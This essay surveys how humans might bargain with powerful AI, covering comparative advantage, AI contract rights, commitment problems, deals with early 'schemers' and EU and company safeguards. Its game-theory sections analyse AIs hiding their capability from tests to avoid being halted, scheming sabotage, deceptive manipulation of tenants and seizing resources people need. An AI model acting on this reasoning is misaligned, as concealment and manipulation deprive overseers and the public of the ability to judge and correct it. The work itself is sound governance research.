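Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why an AI that was better than people at mining might still trade for their zinc. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is twice as fast, but doing the return herself would lose her $500 in billings, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

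The same logic can apply to an AI. Suppose it can use an hour of computing time either for research worth $1,000 or to steer robots through 50 repairs in a data centre. Each repair costs it $20 of research. A technician who does one repair an hour could charge up to $20 for it, even though the AI is 50 times faster. If the AI got better at research, so that an hour of computing time was worth $5,000, the technician could charge up to $100. This is why the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people might keep well-paid jobs however good AI became.

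But the technician's pay depends on compute staying scarce. If the AI had so many chips that an extra hour of computing time was worth only $10, it would pay at most 20 cents for a repair. Both sides would still gain from the trade, but nobody could live on 20 cents an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that some work will be worth trading, but, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, it doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

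Even $20 an hour might not be enough to live on, because the AI could bid up the price of the food, energy and land that people need. If the resources that support the technician for an hour would let the AI build and run enough extra chips to do two repairs, the AI would get more repairs by taking those resources than by hiring the technician. A reader's comment under *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes this point and concludes that people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory". Alice couldn't replace Betty this way, because she can't turn Betty's food into more hours of her own time.

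Horses went through something similar. Mohseni notes that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers could still have found some work for a horse, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and pasture.

Unlike horses, people own things, and could live by selling or renting their land to an AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that sales would support trade only until the AI had bought what it wanted. Rent could support people for much longer, but only if the AI respected their ownership, and an AI that could take the land would need a reason to pay rent instead.

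Smith did not claim that good jobs were certain, and in a later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* stressed that the argument depends on a constraint that limits the amount of AI but doesn't apply to people. Smith's two examples are scarce compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. As Mohseni notes, Smith accepts that without such a constraint, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

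### Giving AIs the right to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein want to use trade to prevent a war between humans and AIs. Under current law, companies own their AIs and can delete or retrain them at will. A company would gain by replacing an AI whose goals differed from its own, and the AI would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining an AI as an attack on it. Each side would also have reason to attack with full force, because a weaker attack would leave the other able to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these illustrative payoffs.

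| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play only once. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked.

The obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish the AI won't deter it if it already expects deletion. A promise not to delete it isn't very believable, because humans would lose something every time they kept the promise. The two sides also couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

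Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which the law already gives to companies. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each such deal is worth 3 units to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than 5,000 units, which is more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

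This calculation makes the strange assumption that an attack is worth 5,000 in total whenever it happens, as if the attacker lost everything it had already earned from trade. An AI that could keep its earnings would compare the 5,000 only with what it expected to earn from future deals. It would gain from a surprise attack as soon as it expected fewer than 1,667 more deals.

Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, which could mean that no number of deals would be enough. They suggest it would only mean that more deals were needed. If each deal were worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of them would be worth only 3,000 in total. For trade to beat a surprise attack, the drop in value from one deal to the next has to be below 0.06%. That might not be hard if AIs made thousands of deals a day, but the result then depends on how much trade there is and how patient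 the AI is.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict, each is better off attacking if it expects the other to attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this problem and argue that humans should grant the rights early, while they can still easily control AIs, to show that they intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have had less religious conflict, and in a randomized experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging about trade with AIs of roughly human ability, but they are much weaker evidence about a superintelligent AI, because neither side in these cases could easily replace everything the other offered.

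Salib and Goldstein exclude from their proposal AIs that could defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves and had nothing to gain from trading with it. If the first AIs considered for rights were that powerful, they write, humans would die whether or not they granted those rights.

Salib and Goldstein argue that whether a superintelligent AI would trade with people can depend on which resource it lacks. In one example, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every task. It may hire people to look after its computers if it is short of chips, because people don't need AI chips to live. But if it is short of energy, it will do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and be left short of chips.

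But an AI that could build fusion reactors could probably build chip factories too. Once it could turn energy and raw materials into chips, a chip shortage would give it a reason to want more of both, which people also need. Salib and Goldstein's own energy example shows that an AI could lose its reasons to trade well before it was close to omnipotent, although they suggest it would keep them until then.

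### Competition between AIs

Mohseni shows that if several AIs wanted human help, their bidding could raise people's share of resources only up to the value of what people add. In a worked example from Mohseni's model, an AI has a capability of 100. Suppose it could produce 70 without people, an independence of 0.7. If two such AIs compete for human help, the loser produces 70 alone. The winner could produce 100 if it kept all the resources, so it can give people up to 30% of them before it would do better to lose.

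The table compares this with a single AI that has nearly all the bargaining power, assuming people would be even worse off without a deal. Before AI, the human payoff was 0.63.

| AI's independence | Human payoff with a single AI | Human share with competing AIs | Human payoff with competing AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 20% | 0.63 |
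| 0.9 | 0.39 | 10% | 0.39 |

Competition among AIs helps people a great deal while AIs still need them. When AI independence is 0.8, competition barely keeps people as well off as they were before AI, and at 0.9 it adds nothing. Above 0.9 no AI would bid, because human help would be worth less than the resources needed to sustain it, which are a tenth of the total.

AIs might also compete with each other less than we would expect from their number. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. People, meanwhile, compete with each other. If an AI can get the same work from any of several groups, the groups will undercut one another until each is no better off than it would have been without a deal. A union of all the groups could prevent this, provided that none made a separate deal and the AI couldn't do the work itself.

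### Chips, energy and land

Most of the disagreement depends on the factual question of whether the land, energy and materials that support people would produce more of what the AI wants if it used them itself. If they wouldn't, even a selfish AI has a reason to keep people alive and productive, and Thompson's argument and Salib and Goldstein's can both work. If they would, comparative advantage won't save people, and neither will the AI's patience or competition from its rivals.

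The two sides largely agree on what would follow from each answer, but they disagree about how long people will be worth the resources needed to support them. Salib and Goldstein think it could be a very long time, and speculate that AIs trained on human writing might simply prefer people to do certain jobs. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.

Current conditions favour trade. AI companies are short of chips, and they need people to build factories, run power stations and maintain data centres. But this doesn't show that a superintelligent AI would need people. Chips are scarce partly because factories take years to build, and an AI with capable robots could build more factories.

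Governments could try to keep people valuable by limiting the land and energy that data centres can use, as in Smith's second example. A superintelligent AI would gain by breaking such a limit, so the limit would hold only if someone could still punish the AI for breaking it.

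## Why promises fail when power is shifting

While people could still punish an AI, it might promise to respect limits on its land and energy forever. It would give up little by promising, and once it was strong enough to ignore people, it would have no reason to keep its word. People who foresaw this would refuse the deal, even if both sides stood to gain from it. This is a commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it.

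### A two-period example

Suppose there is 1 unit to share in each of two periods. Humans can halt AI development now, which wastes some of what the AI could have produced but stops it from getting stronger. Humans then get 0.7 and the AI gets 0.1 in each period. If development continues, the AI will be strong enough in the second period to keep 0.8 and give humans only 0.2.

| | Humans, both periods | AI, both periods |
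|---|---|---|
| Humans halt development | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Development continues, and the AI gives humans the whole first unit | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Development continues, and humans get 0.75 in each period | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Without a believable promise, the AI can offer at most the whole first unit. Humans would then get 1.2 in total, so they prefer to halt. Both sides would do better than if humans halted if the AI gave humans 0.75 in each period. But in the second period, the AI would get 0.25 by keeping a promise to do so and 0.8 by breaking it. Humans expect it to break the promise, so they halt, which wastes 0.4 units.

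*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this reasoning to explain why a declining country might attack a rising one. The declining country fears the peace it would have to accept later, so it may fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, and even if neither country has misjudged the other or wants conquest for its own sake. In 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise Austria that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed anyway. Fearon thinks this logic made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

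Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this failure in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus. In the example, the AI gets 0.2 in total if humans halt and can take 0.8 if they wait, a shift of 0.6. The surplus is only 0.4, which is the 2 units available minus the 1.6 that the two sides get if humans halt. If the stronger AI would still leave humans 0.4 in the second period, the shift would also be 0.4, and giving humans the whole first unit would be just enough to compensate them. Gradual changes in power are therefore much easier to bargain over than sudden ones.

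A long future makes the problem worse. If the second period lasted nine times as long as the first, humans would get 7 units from halting and at most 2.8 from continuing, because no transfer the AI could make at the start would make up for such a long decline.

Fearon notes that the declining side has a commitment problem too. Humans could avoid halting now if they could commit to fighting later for better terms, but when the time came, they would probably accept 0.2 rather than fight a much stronger AI.

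### Misjudged strength, sudden jumps and missing conventions

Goldstein argues that humans and AI would be unusually likely to fail to reach a peaceful deal. The argument applies only while people could still fight an AI or halt its development.

Two sides that would both keep their promises can still fail to agree if they disagree about who would win a fight. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. If each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, each expects to get 40% of the original total from war, and many peaceful splits would give both more. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56%, and no split can give both that much.

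An AI's strength is hard to measure because test scores can't be converted into odds of winning a war. People may also struggle to understand how it thinks, since its strategies come from training rather than a designer's plan. Goldstein adds that AIs and people may analyse the same information differently, and that people who have only known AIs as obedient tools may be overconfident.

An AI that knew its own strength might be unable to prove it. In 1904 Japan's army chief thought Japan had an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Fearon explains that Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and that revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a weakness in human defences would have the same difficulty.

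AI could also cause sudden shifts in power, which are dangerous under Powell's condition. New abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers add data and compute, and AIs that improve AI could speed this up. Some concessions would themselves shift power. If people let an AI improve itself, it will be stronger in the next negotiation, and if the AI accepts an off-switch, it will be weaker. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands. The Finns refused partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

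The last of Goldstein's causes is a lack of natural points of agreement. Countries at war often limit the fighting without discussing it, for example by stopping at a shoreline or not using gas. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Shared conventions can create that confidence, but many depend on both sides having similar things to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

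This seems to be the weakest of Goldstein's points, because an AI trained on human writing would know human conventions well and could discuss limits openly. But it might still have nothing comparable to lose by breaking them.

### Trust in one direction

The commitment problem is worse for the side that is less able to predict the other. An AI that predicted people well could tell which promises they would keep, so it could safely do its part of a deal first and wait for them to do theirs. People who couldn't predict the AI wouldn't know whether to believe its promises. Today's models predict crowds much better than individuals, so they can't yet reliably tell whether a particular person will keep a promise.

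In the two-period example, suppose humans think the AI may be the kind that keeps its word. The table shows how likely they must think this is before they prefer a deal to halting.

| What the AI offers | Humans get if it keeps its word | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 now and 0.75 later | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 now and 0.5 later | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1 now and 0.8 later | 1.8 | 33% |

Humans need less trust if the AI gives them more at the start or promises them more later. But the last offer would leave an honest AI with only 0.2, no more than it would get if humans halted it. A dishonest AI could make the same offer, break its promise and keep 0.8. People therefore learn little from a generous promise about which kind of AI they are dealing with. An honest AI that can't prove its honesty also loses, because people may halt it anyway.

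### When humans would halt

Mohseni adds a similar choice to the model of exchange and alignment described earlier. After a first period, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep their current terms. Otherwise the two sides bargain again once the AI is stronger. Humans halt if they expect worse terms later (Theorem 5). If they would halt the transition at one level of AI independence, they would also halt it at any higher level, and the same holds for the AI's bargaining power and for human losses without a deal. If the AI could commit itself to a later share, humans would halt only when no later share could leave one side better off and the other no worse off.

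Moderate alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, and its later independence and bargaining power take many values. Humans halt wastefully in 65% of cases when alignment is 0 and in 86% when it is 0.8. At 0.8, a weak AI gives humans all the resources, so they have a lot to lose, but the stronger AI gives them much less. Wasteful halts fall to 43% of cases at an alignment of 0.99 and disappear at 0.998. Like Mohseni's earlier percentages, these aren't forecasts.

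### Why a capable AI might look weak

Humans can halt at the right time only if they know how capable the AI is. Mohseni's Theorem 6 shows how a rule of halting every highly capable AI could be self-defeating.

Suppose a highly capable AI scores 10 if it continues and 0 if it is halted. It can pretend to be weak, which lowers its score by 1, and tests catch 40% of AIs that pretend. An AI that shows its strength is halted and scores 0. One that hides its strength scores 60% of 10, minus 1, which is 5 on average. In this example, hiding is better for the AI unless the tests catch at least 90% of the AIs that try it.

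That calculation doesn't depend on whether the AI is aligned. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide, because it may also value the good it could do for people if they let it continue. Imagine 100 highly capable AIs, half of them aligned. All of them hide, and the tests catch 20 aligned and 20 misaligned ones. Half of the AIs caught hiding are aligned, the same share as in the original 100, so concealment is no evidence of misalignment.

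Humans halt capable AIs in this model because they can't tell which are aligned. Suppose an aligned one would benefit humans by 4, a misaligned one would harm them by 10, and the two kinds are equally common. Letting a capable AI continue then leaves humans worse off by 3 on average. Suppose also that each weak AI benefits them by 1 and that a fifth of AIs are highly capable. If no AI concealed its capability in tests, humans would gain an average of 0.8 per AI. Concealment reduces this to 0.44, which is still positive, so humans let AIs that look weak continue. If more than about 36% of AIs were highly capable, humans would stop trusting weak test results and Mohseni's result would no longer apply.

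The theorem also assumes that an aligned AI is willing to deceive people for their own good. If its developers had made it value honesty highly, it might reveal its strength even though people would halt it. Concealment would then be evidence of misalignment. But if people started sparing AIs that were open about their strength, misaligned AIs would have a reason to be open too.

Mohseni concludes that decisions to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone. Another remedy would be to reward honesty. In the example, a capable AI would show its strength if it believed people would give it something worth more than 5 for doing so.

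### Enforcers and reputation

An outside enforcer is the usual solution to a commitment problem. In the two-period example, the AI gains 0.55 by breaking its promise of 0.75, so a court that could fine it more than 0.55 would make the promise believable. This is part of the case for giving AIs contract rights.

The court would first have to know what the AI had agreed to, a problem *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises for contracts that AI agents negotiate themselves. It would also have to know which AI had agreed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told to book one to Copenhagen. They are the same model but may have conflicting goals, so it isn't obvious that one copy's promise should bind the other.

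Better records could solve both problems, but they wouldn't help a court that the AI could outwit or overpower. Mohseni points out that if a law still binds an AI after people have lost their leverage, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself. People would then need the enforcer to be aligned.

Reputation can enforce a promise without a court, as long as the AI expects to need people's trust again and values that trust at more than the 0.55 it would gain by cheating. A superintelligent AI that no longer needed people would lose nothing if they stopped trusting it, though it might care what other AIs thought. Fearon compares countries to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would like to shoot the other in the back, and a reputation for revenge doesn't help the one who is killed first. Nor would it help people if the AI's first betrayal left them unable to respond.

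A rising power can also make itself less threatening by giving up some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI could similarly leave chip factories and power stations under human control. That would be more convincing than a promise, but only as long as the AI couldn't build its own or trick people into handing them over.

### Deals with today's AIs

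Most recent proposals for deals concern AIs that are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) imagines such an AI in 2028, a "schemer" that secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Because it has little chance of gaining power and expects a stronger model, perhaps with different goals, to replace it soon, it might agree to reveal its sabotage and point out security holes. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

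Here the AI acts first and people hand over resources later, so much of the problem is whether the AI can trust people. Suppose it has a 1% chance of controlling the future and values resources in proportion to their amount. It should accept an offer of 2% of future resources if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep their promise. If it thinks they are only 10% likely to keep it, they have to offer more than 10%. Redwood Research notes that a very high offer may be harder to believe.

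Current AIs have good reason to doubt people's promises. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as epistemically vulnerable because people have so much control over them. Researchers often place AIs in fictional situations to see how they behave, so a real offer could look like another test. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) reports a proposal that companies mark real offers with a trustworthy "honest" tag and compensate AIs they have deceived in tests.

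The article also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and sometimes offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it raise its objections with Fish. The experiment shows that an offer can change what an AI does, but it isn't evidence that payment would win over an AI determined to gain power. Payment could even backfire. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme more to have more evidence to sell.

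*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) suggests that people should first consider deals that both sides can complete soon. People can check evidence of misalignment almost at once, but they may need years to judge safety research, and a promise not to take over is even harder to verify. A company has no authority to promise future resources on humanity's behalf. There may also be little time for deals, because one jump in capability could turn an AI that isn't worth trading with into one that wouldn't be satisfied by anything people could reasonably offer.

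None of these deals would bind a later superintelligent AI that hadn't agreed to them. Before that AI existed, though, they could still help people find out how capable and how well aligned their AIs were.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only before the outcome is known. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of ending up with everything, but would rather have half for certain. They should agree now to split everything equally, because whoever wins will have no reason to agree afterwards. But the winner will also have no reason to keep the agreement unless something forces it to.

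### Goals built into the AI

An AI that wanted to keep its promises wouldn't need an enforcer, and greater intelligence wouldn't give it a reason to look for loopholes. Such a motive is the only one of these devices that doesn't depend on people, or some other enforcer, remaining capable enough to constrain the AI.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a goal for AI and proves, in a model with one person, that an AI with this goal does best by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway. The person can then plan around the commitment. The result applies to an AI that already has this goal, but it doesn't show how to make a hostile AI keep a promise.

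People would also need to know that the AI really had such a goal. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents could make commitments to each other based on their values, and lists as an open problem how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. A superintelligent AI would probably be very good at making such false claims. People would need either a way to examine its goals directly or a reliable record of how its developers had trained it. They would also need some assurance that it wouldn't change its goals or build a successor that lacked them.

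The parties to a commitment also have to bargain over its terms. Mohseni therefore advises people to build commitment devices while they can still halt the transition to more capable, independent AI, because terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater power.

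## Laws and safeguards for the weaker side

Lawmakers have so far protected the weaker side mainly from manipulation. Some proposals would give people better representation, and others would preserve their power to withhold something an AI needs. Nearly all of these safeguards depend on an enforcer who understands what the AI is doing and can make it stop. Both are much easier with today's AIs than they would be with a superintelligent one.

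### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI systems since February 2025. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists this as one of nine prohibited practices. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a start-up built the landlord's negotiating agent on another company's model, a national authority would usually oversee the agent.

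The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- Someone markets, deploys or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or do so in practice, so that people make decisions they would not otherwise have made.
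- Those decisions cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the techniques, the decisions and the harm. It does not require intent to manipulate, but a company can be exempt if the effect was incidental and it took suitable precautions.

Suppose a landlord's AI gets a tenant to agree to pay £80 more a month by inventing a rival applicant. The technique is deceptive, but a regulator would have to decide whether losing £960 a year is significant harm. The answer could depend on how vulnerable the tenant is and how many other tenants heard the same lie.

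Much of the persuasion that worked in experiments would not break the ban. The ban even allows an AI to appeal to people's emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. A company also doesn't break the ban if its AI misleads people by mistake, as long as the company has warned them that such mistakes can happen. A tenant who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes, several of them wrong by mistake, may therefore have no case under the ban.

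Causation is also hard to prove. In Google DeepMind's experiments, an AI told to manipulate people changed only slightly more minds about a policy than one told not to deceive them, so most of the people who switched sides would probably have done so without the manipulation. A regulator could detect an effect across thousands of people but be unable to identify whose decisions the manipulation had changed. The ban covers harm to groups as well as to individuals, which makes this less of an obstacle.

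Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users that they are AI. This prevents one kind of deception, but the voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew they were talking to an AI and it still changed their preferences.

The Act relies on penalties for companies. This makes sense while AI is a tool, because a company can change its product to avoid a penalty. But penalties would do little to restrain an AI that pursued its own goals and could hide its actions from the company.

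### What AI companies promise to test

The companies that make the most advanced models have extra duties under the Act, and most have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, republished by the Future of Life Institute, requires them to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That would cover an AI that misled the few people negotiating on everyone's behalf.

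Signatories have to assess these risks before they release a model, usually with help from independent evaluators. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most risks. That is long enough to repeat a short persuasion experiment, but too short to find out how people treat an adviser after it has been right for two years.

If a company doesn't meet its obligations under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand information or access to the model, order changes, fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical talks with companies. An official also promised a "constructive dialogue" in Tech Policy Press's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

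The companies' own safety frameworks treat persuasion differently. Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company took precautions. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this level exploratory. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists manipulation under misuse, so the level mainly covers people who use a model to manipulate others. A separate chapter covers misalignment, which would include an AI that manipulated people for its own purposes, but that chapter has no level for manipulation. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

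OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi accepted that persuasion also needs a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

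OpenAI now covers harmful manipulation again, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework sets risk tiers for the same four dangers as the European code, which suggests that OpenAI added manipulation back because of the code.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it, saying the ability was too poorly understood. Anthropic has since signed the European code, which commits it to assessing that danger.

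Tests like these could give people a warning while models are still weak enough to measure. They would be much less reliable with a superintelligent AI, which might notice the test and hide its skill. The staff who decide whether to release the model would also be among the first people it could try to persuade.

### Limits on watching and adapting

Another approach is to stop an AI from learning what persuades each person. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* compares the danger to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, adjusts the heating and measures again. An AI could similarly try an argument, watch the person's face, change its approach and repeat until the person agreed. Rosenberg would ban AI agents from using such real-time feedback loops to make themselves more persuasive.

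Rosenberg also proposes several narrower rules. Companies that sell smart glasses could track where users go but not keep the records. They would have to tell users when a device was monitoring their emotions, and an AI salesperson would have to name its sponsor. Rosenberg would outlaw blending a user's features into an AI's face, which can make people trust the AI more.

These rules would restrict an AI's experience of individuals, and so its ability to predict them. The narrower ones seem practical. The ban on feedback loops is harder to define, because a good tutor also watches for confusion and tries another explanation. A ban could apply only when somebody else is paying to influence the user, but then it wouldn't cover an AI with goals of its own. A superintelligent AI might also predict people's reactions well enough to choose the right argument the first time, without needing feedback.

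### Representatives and loyal advisers

A tenant who can't out-negotiate the landlord's AI could use an AI to negotiate too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and keep up with AI competitors. Anthropic's Project Deal showed that agents can do this for small purchases, but people with the weaker model got worse prices. Giving tenants a delegate therefore wouldn't be enough if landlords could afford better models.

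In the earlier example with 100 units, a representative as skilled as the AI could raise what humans get from 44 to 60. But if the AI could secure all 100 units alone, there would be no surplus to bargain over, so even a perfect negotiator could gain nothing for humans.

People would also need their representative to be loyal. Lawyers and trustees already have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the people they serve before their own and to avoid conflicts of interest. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) argues for extending similar duties to online companies that hold people's personal data. An AI adviser with such a duty couldn't recommend a flat in return for payment from the landlord.

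In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. AI creates a further conflict because copies of one model could represent both a landlord and their tenant. A human lawyer usually couldn't act for both. Regulators could require the two sides to use different companies' models, although models with similar training might still share weaknesses.

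A duty of loyalty also deters disloyalty only if someone can detect it. If an auditor's random checks have a 5% chance of reaching a profitable lie, as in the earlier example of the politician's adviser, the fine must exceed 20 times the profit to make lying unprofitable. Courts can impose fines that large on a company. But an auditor checking a superintelligent adviser might examine the false claim and still not recognise it as a lie.

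### What contract law can undo

When a weaker party has already agreed to a bad deal, a court can sometimes release them from it.

English courts set a contract aside for undue influence when one party has abused its influence over another. The weaker party often needs to show only that they trusted the stronger one to look after their affairs and that the deal is hard to explain by ordinary motives. The stronger party then has to prove that the weaker one decided freely, usually by showing that the weaker party had independent advice. In relationships such as solicitor and client, the court presumes the influence without further proof. A tenant who had relied for years on an AI adviser and then signed a ruinous lease with the company behind the adviser could make a similar argument.

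Unconscionability covers deals between strangers. The leading American case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965). A shop in Washington sold goods on credit and kept a claim on everything a customer had bought until they had paid for all of it. Ora Lee Williams missed payments on a stereo, and the shop tried to take back things she had bought years before. The appeals court ruled that courts could refuse to enforce such a contract if the buyer had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the seller. American courts generally look for both, so neither a freely chosen harsh price nor pressure that led to a fair deal is enough.

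Both doctrines need a court stronger than either party. The judge has to work out what happened, which is difficult if one party is far better than the judge at explaining things and may have prepared the evidence. The court then has to make the stronger party give back what it gained. A landlord obeys because the state can seize the building, but an AI that no state could overpower would obey only if it wanted to. The same problem would arise if AIs had contract rights.

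Even a powerful court may not be able to repair the damage, because cancelling a deal returns people to whatever fallback they have at that point. Take the earlier case in which humans accept 45 units because they wrongly believe their fallback is 10. If a court cancels the agreement, they return to their real fallback of 40 and can negotiate again with better information, perhaps for 60. But if the AI has meanwhile reduced their real fallback to 10, cancelling the agreement leaves them with 10. The court would then do better to rewrite the unfair terms, but it would need to know what fair terms would have been.

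### Control of chips and data centres

Governments could try to keep people's fallback from getting worse by controlling the chips that AI runs on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Advanced chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and very few companies can make them. A government that controlled the chips could limit how many copies of an AI ran and shut down an AI that broke an agreement.

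This leverage doesn't depend on out-arguing the AI, although the people who control the switch would still have to resist persuasion. The leverage would last until the AI could make its own chips or take over the factories.

Mohseni's Theorem 8 shows that needing chips doesn't make an AI pay everyone who supplies them. For example, two countries might each be able to provide all the chips and power an AI needs. Both had 50 units before AI and would have 20 without a deal. If one asks for 35, the other can ask for 34 and win the contract, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 20, even if the AI depends completely on chips.

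Differences between the countries help only a little. If their fallbacks are 20 and 30, the country with the lower fallback can ask for just under 30 and still win the deal, but it remains worse off than before AI. Like the competing groups of workers described earlier, the countries would do better to sell together, as long as no supplier stayed out.

### Which people would benefit

A group that did control the supply might protect only its own interests. In Mohseni's calculation, 5% of the population controls what an AI with a capability of 100 depends on. This elite would stay better off than before AI until the AI's independence reached about 0.92, even if the AI cared nothing for people. Everyone else would stay better off only if the AI's alignment were at least 0.81 at an independence of 0.5, and at least 0.96 at an independence of 0.9.

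The gap comes from assuming that the other 95% have less bargaining power than the elite and more to lose if talks fail. If they had as much bargaining power as the elite and as little to lose, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The assumption is plausible because an AI or an elite can replace one ordinary worker with another.

An elite with obedient AIs would also need less help from other people. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings have to convince people to take part. AI workers could remove that check, and developers might secretly train them to be loyal to one person or company.

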